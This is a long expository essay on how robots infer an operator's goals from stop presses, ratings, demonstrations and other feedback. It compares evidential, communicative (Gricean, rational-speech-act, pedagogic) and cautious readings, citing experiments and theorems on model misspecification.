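Other researchers put the reason for a stop in the past. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in dexterous manipulation, deducts a penalty from the steps just before an intervention, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. If the penalty starts at 1 and halves each time, the last three steps lose 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat a stop as the point where the operator's patience runs out. Each action has a cost Δ, the amount by which it falls short of the best available action, and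 the chance of a stop at step τ, if none has come before, is

*h*(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ (Δ_τ + ρ Δ_{τ−1} + ρ² Δ_{τ−2} + …)).

A larger λ means a less forgiving operator, and ρ measures how well they remember earlier mistakes. With λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and a robot that loses a point at every step, the chance is 39% at the first step, 53% at the second and 58% at the third.

The two kinds of model attribute the stop signal to different behaviour. Suppose the robot hesitates at the edge of the rug for ten seconds, then sets off across it, and the operator presses stop. The robot should reconsider the crossing if the operator pressed stop because of what it was about to do. But if the operator was reacting to what it had already done, the crossing may be fine, and the robot should stop hesitating.

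Data from real people suggest that, at least for some tasks, people step in because of the robot's past progress. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps over 24 runs. They trained a separate program to judge how good each move and each position was. The moments when people stepped in differed from others in that the robot's position had stopped improving, or had got worse, over the preceding stretch. The program rated the robot's moves at those moments nearly the same as its other moves, so single bad moves don't seem to explain why people stepped in.

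Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor who becomes more likely to intervene when recent progress falls below a threshold. It ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as the real people had. A simulated supervisor who reacted to single bad actions matched the people's ranking less closely. I would not rely on the perfect agreement, because they had tuned the better supervisor on data from real people and six algorithms are not many. But the finding about stalled progress fits poorly with any model in which a person reacts to one bad move. It also fits poorly with the simulations of Baur and colleagues, who set ρ to 0.1, so that nine-tenths of each mistake is forgotten by the next step.

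These eight people were helping a robot learn a task, and could wait to see what it did. Somebody who stops a robot at the top of a staircase is reacting to what is about to happen, however well the robot has done so far. A sensible system would probably keep both explanations open and choose between them based on the situation.

### Multiplying signals together

An operator rarely leaves just one signal. To combine several, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods, giving each kind of signal its own choice set, grounding and β:

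P(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ | *r*) = P(*c*₁ | *r*) × … × P(*c*ₙ | *r*).

Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the rug doesn't matter. The press on Monday multiplies the odds on goal B by 7.4 and raises its probability to 0.45. On Tuesday the robot crosses again, and the operator's thumbs-down multiplies the odds by another 2.7, which raises the probability to 0.69. The rug's condition can also be evidence. If the rug is spotless in a busy corridor, people have probably been walking round it, and Jeon and colleagues show how to treat the state of a room as a choice its occupants have made.

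They illustrate the method with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, starting from 1,371 candidate weightings. A designer first writes a score that works in two training scenes, and the robot treats it as evidence rather than as final (inverse reward design). Many weightings remain, and some produce bad behaviour in two new scenes. One improved trajectory and one comparison then eliminate every weighting that gives the wrong behaviour in any of the four scenes. The example is hand-picked, but it shows how signals that are weak alone can rule out errors that the others miss.

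Multiplication is valid only if the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the goal is known, one signal doesn't help predict the next. Operators' moods, habits and mistaken beliefs can break this condition because they last longer than one press. If the robot treats two presses as independent, it multiplies the odds on B by about 55, which raises B's probability from 0.1 to 0.86. But if the operator pressed both times because they wrongly believed the wheels were muddy, the second press added almost no evidence, and the robot still counted it in full. The same double-counting happens when someone presses stop and then gives one star for the same incident.

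### Why stop, and not something else?

The independence assumption also fails when the operator has several controls within reach, because using one means passing over the others. Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice*. They model it with the same formula one level up:

P(control *i* | *r*) = exp(β₀ *R*ᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ *R*ⱼ),

where *R*ᵢ is the average reward of what the operator would bring about with control *i*, and β₀ describes how well they choose between controls.

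Suppose the operator can also use a joystick to steer the delivery robot round the rug. If the rug is the problem, steering is worth 2 points more than halting, because the parcel still arrives. If the robot is heading for the wrong room, steering is worth 2 points less, because the robot carries on to the wrong place. With β₀ = 1, an operator who intervenes will choose stop over the joystick 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. A stop press alone might not have separated the two explanations, but if they start at even odds, knowing that the operator pressed stop instead of using the joystick raises the probability of the wrong room to 88%.

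Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with lava, where a simulated person could either switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout every correction led through lava, so switching off was the better choice, and a robot that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In the other layout a correction was better, and the robot inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important. In new environments this robot had lower regret than one that considered only the signal itself. The advantage grew with β₀ and disappeared at β₀ = 0, where people picked a control at random.

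The method can also backfire. When the simulated people picked at random but the robot assumed they had chosen carefully, its beliefs went badly wrong and its expected regret was high. When people chose with at least moderate care, having the right β₀ mattered much less. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between controls. An operator who has forgotten about the joystick gives the robot no reason to suspect the wrong room, yet the robot would be 88% sure of it. The eBay users in Frik and colleagues' study disagreed about what a thumb rated, so a designer should be slow to assume that operators know all their options.

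### Tests with several kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten environments. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, typically from 10,000 short stretches of behaviour, then averaged the six models' predictions. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single model. For Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than a typical single model, and sometimes worse.

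Averaging finished models is not the same as multiplying likelihoods. Models trained separately can put their scores on different scales, and the average ignores how much evidence stands behind each one. Baur and colleagues instead infer a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. They tested this on three grid worlds and three standard control problems. In their results, 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward function and 0 is the score of random behaviour, averaged over ten runs:

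| Task | Stops alone | Best single kind | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 90.0 | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 46.1 | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.5 | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 96.5 | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 69.3 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 |

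The stops did surprisingly well for a signal that carries so little information, though the grid-world experiments used 256 stops and only one demonstration. The combination also had more total feedback than any single kind. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the control problems, but in the grid worlds it was often better to use only one informative kind.

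Their most useful experiment gave the system a wrong model of the operator. The simulated operator was twenty times less ready to press stop than the system's model predicted, so the system treated long silences as approval. With stops alone, it kept only 35% of its normal score in the cliff world and 22% in the sparse one. With all four kinds of feedback, it kept 100% and 90%. Misread comparisons and ratings also did little harm, as long as the system had the other kinds of feedback to outweigh them.

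Demonstrations were the exception. When the system treated very careless demonstrations as nearly perfect, the combination kept only 38% of its score in the cliff world and 50% in the sparse one. Misreading all four kinds at once was hardly any worse. This is probably because the combination multiplies factors, and a demonstration contributes one for every action in it. A high assumed β makes each factor sharp, so a source wrongly treated as reliable can outweigh the others.

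## The communicative reading: the signal as a message

The communicative reading treats the operator's signal as a message. The operator chose it expecting the robot to interpret it, and the robot can use that fact to work out what they meant. On the evidence reading, the operator chooses between outcomes and need not know that the robot will learn from the choice, but real operators often do know. Someone who gives a delivery robot two stars usually hopes to change how it drives tomorrow, and picks the rating with that in mind.

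The distinction comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots on a child mean measles, and three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. If the child turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles. But the three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is wrong and it isn't.

On Grice's account, to mean something by an act in the second sense is to intend it to affect an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". In his example, a photograph of Mr X's wife being too friendly with another man would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. But a drawing of the same scene would persuade him only if he realised that the artist was trying to tell him something and wasn't just doodling.

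By this test, some controls are more plausibly messages than others. Grice contrasts a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who waves it down. A stop button that cuts the power to the motor is like the policeman standing in the way, since the robot halts whether or not it recognises what anyone wanted. A thumbs-down is more like the wave. A single press can work in both ways if the operator relies on the wiring to halt the robot and on the robot's understanding for what it does next.

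### What goes without saying

People often mean more than they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan understands that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. Grice called this kind of indirect meaning an *implicature*.

Grice explained it by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate by trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. Barb's answer would be irrelevant if work didn't keep her from the party, so Alan concludes that it does. In the same way, "some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew they all did would have said so. Grice thought these rules applied to cooperative action in general, so that somebody helping to build a house, for example, hands over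 a hammer and not a tennis racket.

When an operator presses the weaker of two buttons, the robot must work out whether the operator meant to rule out the stronger one, much as a listener who hears "some" must work out whether the speaker meant "not all". The press has an implicature only in an extended sense, because it isn't a sentence.

### A panel with two buttons

The *rational speech acts* model expresses this reasoning as arithmetic. Frank and Goodman introduced it in 2012, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out its three steps. Suppose the delivery robot's panel has two buttons, "less" and "stop", and its operator wants either to slow the robot or to halt it. The robot starts by treating these two goals as equally likely. Taken literally, "stop" fits only the goal of halting, but "less" fits both goals,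 because a robot that has halted is also going less fast.

1. The *literal listener* rules out any goal that doesn't fit the button and leaves the rest as they were. After "less", it gives each goal a probability of 0.5. After "stop", it is certain of "halt".
2. The *speaker* chooses a button by how well it would lead the literal listener to the right goal. An operator who wants to reduce the speed can only press "less". For one who wants a halt, "stop" would succeed every time and "less" half the time, so they press "stop" twice as often, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.
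3. The *pragmatic listener* uses those probabilities as likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

After a press on "less", the pragmatic listener therefore calculates

P(reduce | "less") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

The robot is now fairly confident that the operator wants it to slow down, because someone who wanted it to halt would probably have pressed "stop". If an engineer removes the stop button, operators have to press "less" whether they want the robot to slow down or halt, and the probability that they want it to slow down returns to 0.5. Removing the stop button therefore changes what a press on "less" means, even though the "less" button and its label stay the same.

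The general formula for the speaker is

P(button | goal) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(goal | button) − cost(button)]),

where L₀ is the literal listener's probability and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The number α describes how carefully the operator chooses, as β did on the evidence reading. The example used α = 1 and no costs. With α = 2, the robot's confidence in "reduce" rises from 0.75 to 0.83, and with α = 4 it rises to 0.94. If the stop button is under a stiff cover that adds a cost of 1, the figure drops to 0.63, since some operators who want a halt won't bother to lift the cover. The prior still matters too. A robot that began 80% sure that the operator wanted a halt would still think so after "less", but with only 57% confidence.

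This calculation resembles the meta-choice, in which the robot inferred something about the operator's goal from an unused joystick. But here the operator compares what each control would lead the robot to *believe*, rather than what it would make the robot *do*. The difference matters most for ratings, which don't move the robot at all.

Operators can convey more by choosing signals with the listener in mind, but only up to the signal's capacity. A choice between two buttons can convey at most one bit. At α = 1 and even odds, the operator in the example conveys 0.46 bits about their goal, and a perfectly careful one would convey the full bit.

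The model also can't infer a meaning that contradicts the literal one. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a paper on figurative language, proves that the standard pragmatic listener assigns such interpretations zero probability. If an operator only wants the robot to slow down but hits "stop" because it is the biggest button, the robot can't infer this unless it allows for loose or mistaken use as a separate possibility.

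### How well the model predicts people

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the model with sets of three simple objects. One set might contain a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If a speaker who may use only one word says "blue", the model gives a 60% probability that they mean the blue square and 40% that they mean the blue circle, because someone who meant the circle could have said "circle".

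Frank and Goodman divided 745 people recruited online into three groups. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, which measured how much each object stood out. The third was given a familiar word and bet on which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and the listeners' at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Some cases were easy because the word fit only one object. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the listeners' correlation was still 0.87.

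The listeners' bets hardly correlated with how much the objects stood out (0.19). Only this salience combined with informativeness predicted the bets well. This is a reason for a robot to consider both the context and the available buttons.

The alternatives to a signal are easier to identify on a control panel than in language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Grice's reasoning produces too many implicatures. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but it doesn't suggest that fewer than several do, or that the share isn't 13%, even though the speaker could also have said "several" or "13%". Linguists have to explain why "all" counts as an alternative and "several" doesn't, whereas the designer of a panel can simply list its buttons. That list is incomplete if the operator can also signal in other ways, such as shouting at the robot or picking it up.

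### Teacher and learner

The panel example has one message and one interpretation, but an operator and a robot may work together for many steps, each adjusting to the other. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as a game in which both players want to maximise the person's reward function but only the person knows what it is. They prove that a person who acts as if alone, doing what is best for the task, generally does not play the game as well as possible. Some effort spent on showing the robot the goal can gain more reward later than it gives up at first.

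Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve the game using a model of how people teach. The person is *pedagogic*, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot is *pragmatic*, interpreting those actions as the choices of someone who is teaching. Their model of the person is Boltzmann-rational, like the one on the evidence reading, with one addition:

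P(action | goal, *b*) ∝ exp(β *Q*(action, goal, *b*)).

Here *b* is the robot's current belief about the goal, and *Q* is the best total reward the pair can expect after that action. The evidence reading had no *b*, because the operator didn't consider what the robot believed. Including *b* makes the problem circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions the person finds valuable. Fisac and colleagues look for one rule for the person and one for the robot, each right given the other, and calculate both backwards from the end of the task.

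They tested this in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. A person wants soup, but the robot starts by believing they want salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. At one point the person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe can't work out the goal from this. Given the same actions, the pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and switches to soup.

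With four possible recipes and no initial favourite, the chance of cooking the right one was:

| How reliably the person chooses | Person acts as if alone, robot infers from actions | Person teaches, robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large once the person chooses with reasonable care. But Fisac and colleagues computed these figures for simulated people who follow the formula exactly, and the person's behavior and the robot's interpretation of it both differ between the two columns. We can't tell from the table how a pragmatic robot would do with an operator who isn't teaching.

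A later paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), makes it clearer why teaching can help so much. In its example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each partner will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot assigns an 80% probability to B.

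If the person puts a block at the side, that is the only sensible move for A but one of two for B. A robot on the evidence reading therefore raises its probability for A only from 20% to 33%, even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot fills in the side and also completes B, so no move gets the person A. A pragmatic robot reasons as it did with "less" and "stop". Someone who wanted B would have put their block on top, which would have left no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. In the limit where the person is perfectly careful, this robot becomes certain of A after one move, whatever it believed before.

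The proof requires that every goal has its own signal and that sending it carries no penalty. A lone stop button doesn't meet the first condition. An operator might press it to object to the rug, the speed or the destination, and the robot can't work out which, however well it and the operator model each other.

### Instructions and descriptions

A robot can understand a message and still not know how widely to apply it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a guide who advises mushroom pickers. The guide can give an *instruction*, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "blue mushrooms are worth −2". A picker can follow the instruction only where that mushroom grows, but can use the description anywhere.

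In their model the guide cares about the picker's rewards and not just about the picker's beliefs. Which message is better then depends on the *horizon* H, the number of choices that the picker will make before getting more advice:

value of a message = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × average reward later.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator can give an instruction, "turn left here", which is worth 2 points now and nothing later, or a description, "avoid rugs", which is worth 1 point now and 1 later. At H = 1, the instruction is worth 2 and the description 1. At H = 2 they are equal, and at H = 4 the instruction is worth half a point while the description is still worth 1. The operator should therefore give instructions while watching closely and switch to descriptions before leaving the building.

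A pragmatic listener can reverse this reasoning. If the operator gave an order, they were probably thinking about the present situation, so the robot should be slow to generalise from it. If they gave a description, they probably meant it to apply more widely. Sumers and colleagues have the listener infer the horizon and the reward function together by averaging over the horizons the speaker might have had in mind.

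In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 imaginary tourists, choosing messages from drop-down menus, for a total of 2,772. Each tourist was about to visit one mushroom patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that the guide couldn't. People preferred instructions when there was only the visible patch and descriptions otherwise, as the model predicted. Sumers and colleagues then worked out how well different listeners would do in new patches after hearing these messages:

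| Listener | Average reward in new patches |
|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a fixed horizon (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the message | 0.94 |

Oddly, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not quite following the theory even when the experiment fixed the horizon for them. People also preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones that would have earned the tourists more, so they were following something like Grice's rule about truthfulness as well as trying to be useful.

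Wrong assumptions about the horizon can do more damage than this table suggests. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues paired a speaker who considered only the present with a listener who assumed a longer horizon. The listener over-generalised and did worse than one who took the message literally. They treat the speaker as designing a rough reward function for the listener, who then has to infer the real one.

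Most of the benefit in the experiment came from interpreting instructions, which is encouraging for stop buttons, since "stop" is an instruction. But an instruction was evidence of a short horizon only because the guide could have given a description instead. An operator who has only a stop button will press it whether they are thinking about this rug or every rug, so the press is weak evidence of how far to generalise.

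### Whose convention?

All of these models assume that the operator and the robot share a convention, but the operator may know nothing about it. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a blue button and a red button, and a robot that can fetch a blue object or a red one. Pressing blue to get the blue object seems natural, but the mathematics also allows the reverse, which would work just as well if both sides expected it. People usually use whichever convention stands out, and the robot has to use the same one.

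With the "less" and "stop" panel, the operator has to know that both buttons exist, understand the labels as the robot does, and expect the robot to draw conclusions from the choice. If half of all operators have never noticed the stop button, and so press "less" whatever they want, the robot's confidence in "reduce" should be 0.60 instead of 0.75. A robot that is certain of a convention can also make serious mistakes. In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a person who wants shape B and isn't trying to teach will put a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build A.

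The usual reply is that people expect others to interpret what they say, and are likely to expect the same of machines. They leave much unsaid in conversation, including many requests and refusals, and *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) argues that they do the same with language models. Fisac and colleagues expect people to routinely attribute beliefs and intentions to robots. Experiments also suggest that people use reward and punishment to communicate. On this view, a robot that ignores what its operator is trying to convey has a wrong model of the operator too.

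People don't treat machines quite as they treat each other, though. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a paper on alerts in time-critical tasks, reviews the evidence. A decade ago, people adapted to a computer partner, and now they increasingly expect the machine to have adapted to them. But in one experiment, people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from an adult. They rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate highly, so they seem to have doubted its cooperation rather than its competence. The reply depends on whether people also put less into the messages they send to machines, and these findings cover only the messages they receive.

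A robot could instead learn which operators share the convention. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a block-building game in which two speakers, Pia and Lisa, sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the previous structure, which is always right for Pia but right in only 4 of 12 cases for Lisa. The builder earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. Guessing therefore earns an average of 10 points with Pia and −3.3 with Lisa, while asking earns 5 with either. A builder who has learned how each speaker behaves should guess with Pia and ask Lisa whenever a detail is missing.

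People who had played an earlier version of the game moved in that direction. The half who asked any questions did so on 37% of Lisa's turns and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. Three language models from 2025 barely distinguished between the speakers. Given 12 incomplete instructions from each speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia an average of about 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 and 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked both speakers almost no questions and built the right structure only 73% of the time. Yet when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead, GPT-5.1 lowered its ratings the most for Lisa's incomplete instructions, so it had detected that she was unreliable but still guessed when it could have asked.

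## The cautious reading: conclude little and ask

On the cautious reading, a system should above all not make a habit of guessing when it could ask. A robot halted by a button press may infer that the operator objected to the rug, the speed or the room, but that inference rests mostly on assumptions about the operator that the press can't test. So the robot should change little, keep the other explanations open and ask.

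### One press, many goals

The theoretical case comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. One is the reward function *R*. The other is a *planner* *p*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, with all the person's biases and lapses included. An observer sees only the result,

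*p*(*R*) = π,

and has to work back to both parts at once. Without some assumption about the planner this is hopeless, because every reward function fits every policy. For any *R* there is a planner that produces π no matter what the person wants.

The press on the rug fits all of these pairs:

| What the operator wants | How the operator chooses |
|---|---|
| The robot off the rug | Picks the better option |
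| To press stop at this moment, for its own sake | Picks the better option |
| Nothing in particular | Presses at this moment regardless |
| The robot to cross the rug | Always picks the worse option |

The formula from the evidence reading can't exclude the last row, silly as it looks, because it contains only the product β*D*, where *D* is how much better continuing is than halting. An operator with β = 1 and *D* = −2 presses 88% of the time. So does one with β = −1 and *D* = 2, who wants the opposite but usually acts against that preference. No record of presses, however long, can distinguish the two. The evidence reading rules out the second operator by assuming that β is positive.

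Watching the operator in more places doesn't help here, though it did help the robot that always speeds up on rugs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a robot that knows what a person would do in every situation can't tell what they want.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not favour the first row of the table over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that explains the behaviour is enough to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few extra lines of code turn π into the second or third row, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does, or a planner that ignores rewards, so those pairs are about as simple as any can be. The fourth row differs from the first by two minus signs, so those two are about equally simple.

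The sensible pair is probably more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to account for how irrational people are and when. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference and thousands like it.

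The proof has limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's plainer version of the argument, notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and is only suggestive evidence that the simplicity penalties used in machine learning would also fail.

A reader of that version made a more practical objection. That morning the reader had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems enough to rule out any theory in which they wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that one such example rules out some candidate theories, but replied that a great many remain, and that adding enough examples to rule them all out amounts to writing the goal by hand. The reader thought a handful of tests would rule out most of the harmful candidates,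 and the two never settled the disagreement.

The knife test works, but only if we assume that people who don't stab themselves didn't want to. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that can't be learned from observation alone. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Under their result, a robot can still infer what an operator wants, but part of every conclusion comes from assumptions the designer made in advance. If the designer was wrong about the operator, more presses won't necessarily correct the mistake.

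### Wrong about the options

Researchers can measure how much damage a wrong assumption does, at least in simulation. One such assumption is about what else the operator could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper never notices it because its wrapper is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Like the shopper, the operator who had forgotten about the joystick didn't consider every available option.

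This is a case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the robot's model of a person and the real person. Freedman and colleagues sort errors in the choice set by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the person's list includes the best option. They leave out cases where the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot then detects its error and can fall back on a safe default.

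They tested the rest in four 20-by-20 grid worlds, with a goal in one corner and lava in the way. A simulated person chose the best route on their own list. The robot didn't know how the person felt about lava or extra steps, and it inferred their reward function as if they had chosen from a different list. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real list, so negative regret means the error helped.

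| Robot's list, compared with the person's | Who has the best option on their list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Both | 0.04 |
| Too long | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Both | −0.001 |
| Too long | Only the robot | 0.228 |
| Partly different | Only the robot | 2.059 |

The median was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to how well the robot did. The first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Write Regret(*X*, *Y*) for the regret when the person has list *X* and the robot assumes list *Y*. If the person would pick the same option from either list, exchanging the lists only exchanges the two robots in the comparison, so

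Regret(*X*, *Y*) = −Regret(*Y*, *X*).

If both versions of the mistake are equally likely, the average regret is zero. That is little reassurance to a designer who has one robot with one wrong list, because individual results in the first two rows varied widely around their averages.

The average loss in the last row is about nine times the next worst, and the largest single loss was 24.7. In these cases the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person has only two routes in mind, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that route and several shorter, cleaner ones that the person never considered. The robot assumes the person considered them all and chose the longest route with the most lava, so it concludes that they like long routes and lava. Similarly, an operator who parks the robot on the rug because they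 never learned to steer it could seem to want it there.

Freedman and colleagues drew most of their lists at random, but in a fifth grid world they gave the person a believable bias. The person takes "goal" to mean the place where you finish, so they consider only routes that end there. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, and its list includes a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The best route the person considers is long and touches lava. When they choose it, the robot infers that they rejected the lava-free route, which they had never considered, and its regret is 0.666.

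They advise erring towards a long list, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. The table supports this, though a long list still led to some loss when the person had overlooked the best option.

### Wrong about teaching

The communicative reading adds another assumption, that the operator is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to assume teaching when there is none or to miss it when it is there. (Their "literal" robot does infer a goal, so it follows the evidence reading in the sense used here.)

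In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is fine, a person who is simply going somewhere takes each surface half the time, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the person takes the pavement, a robot on the evidence reading that started from even odds lowers the probability that grass is fine to one third, while a robot that expects teaching lowers it to zero. If the person was teaching, the first robot has learned too little. If they were only going somewhere, the second robot is certain without good grounds and will never walk on the grass.

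Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking. Let U(person, robot) be how well the pair does at any task where both want the same outcome. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, doesn't expect it) ≥ U(not teaching, doesn't expect it) ≥ U(not teaching, expects teaching).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes it is working with. The middle step holds because a teacher aims their behaviour at the robot that doesn't expect teaching, and therefore does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. So a pair does at least as well when the robot misses real teaching as when it assumes teaching that isn't there. But the ranking doesn't show how much each pair loses through the mismatch, so a designer would still need some idea of how many operators teach.

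The experimental results give more reason to doubt the communicative reading than the proof does. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people guiding a figure across a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some earned money only for their own score. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn what the learner earned. They tended to visit several safe colours and loop over them. As the proof predicts, a robot did worse when it expected teaching from people who weren't teaching than when it didn't expect teaching from people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't. The difference wasn't significant, but in theory the robot that expected teaching should have done clearly better.

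One reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model fitted only 70% of them better than the non-teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. The first robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

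Modelling people as a mixture of teaching and not teaching predicted their behaviour much better, but a robot using that model inferred their goals no better. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts behaviour better can even be worse for inferring goals. Their example has two goals and three possible behaviours, two of which occur under only one goal each. The better predictor's advantage comes from one of those two, where any model would identify the goal anyway. It does worse on the ambiguous behaviour, and over the whole data set it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the poorer predictor. A designer who checks only how well the robot predicts stop presses could therefore pick the wrong model.

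### Small errors and large ones

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a slight error in the model of a person can ruin the conclusion in theory, but probably doesn't in practice. If every slight error could ruin it, nobody should infer goals from behaviour, since no model of people is perfect.

Their discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model of human behavior and any set of recorded actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the robot to infer a wildly wrong reward function. To construct this hypothetical person, though, Hong and colleagues change the model's probabilities only at the recorded actions. Real people have no reason to deviate from the model at exactly those actions.

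Their good news is a bound. Let θ be the true weights in the reward function and θ̂ the inferred ones. Under a condition on how people respond to rewards,

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × average of KL(real behaviour, assumed behaviour).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and *c* is larger when choices depend more sharply on the weights. Suppose the model predicts that an operator will press stop on a rug 88% of the time. The divergence is 0.027 if they really press it 80% of the time and 0.43 if they press it 50% of the time, so the bound allows a squared error sixteen times as large in the second case. The condition is roughly that improving an option never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another, such as from chocolate to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found simple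 navigation problems that violate this condition, but their results for simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about control, matched the bound's predictions.

Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's location from their play. Its error fell steadily as the researchers shifted its model from a near-perfect pilot towards one that imitated these players, and no small mistake in the model led to a badly wrong guess.

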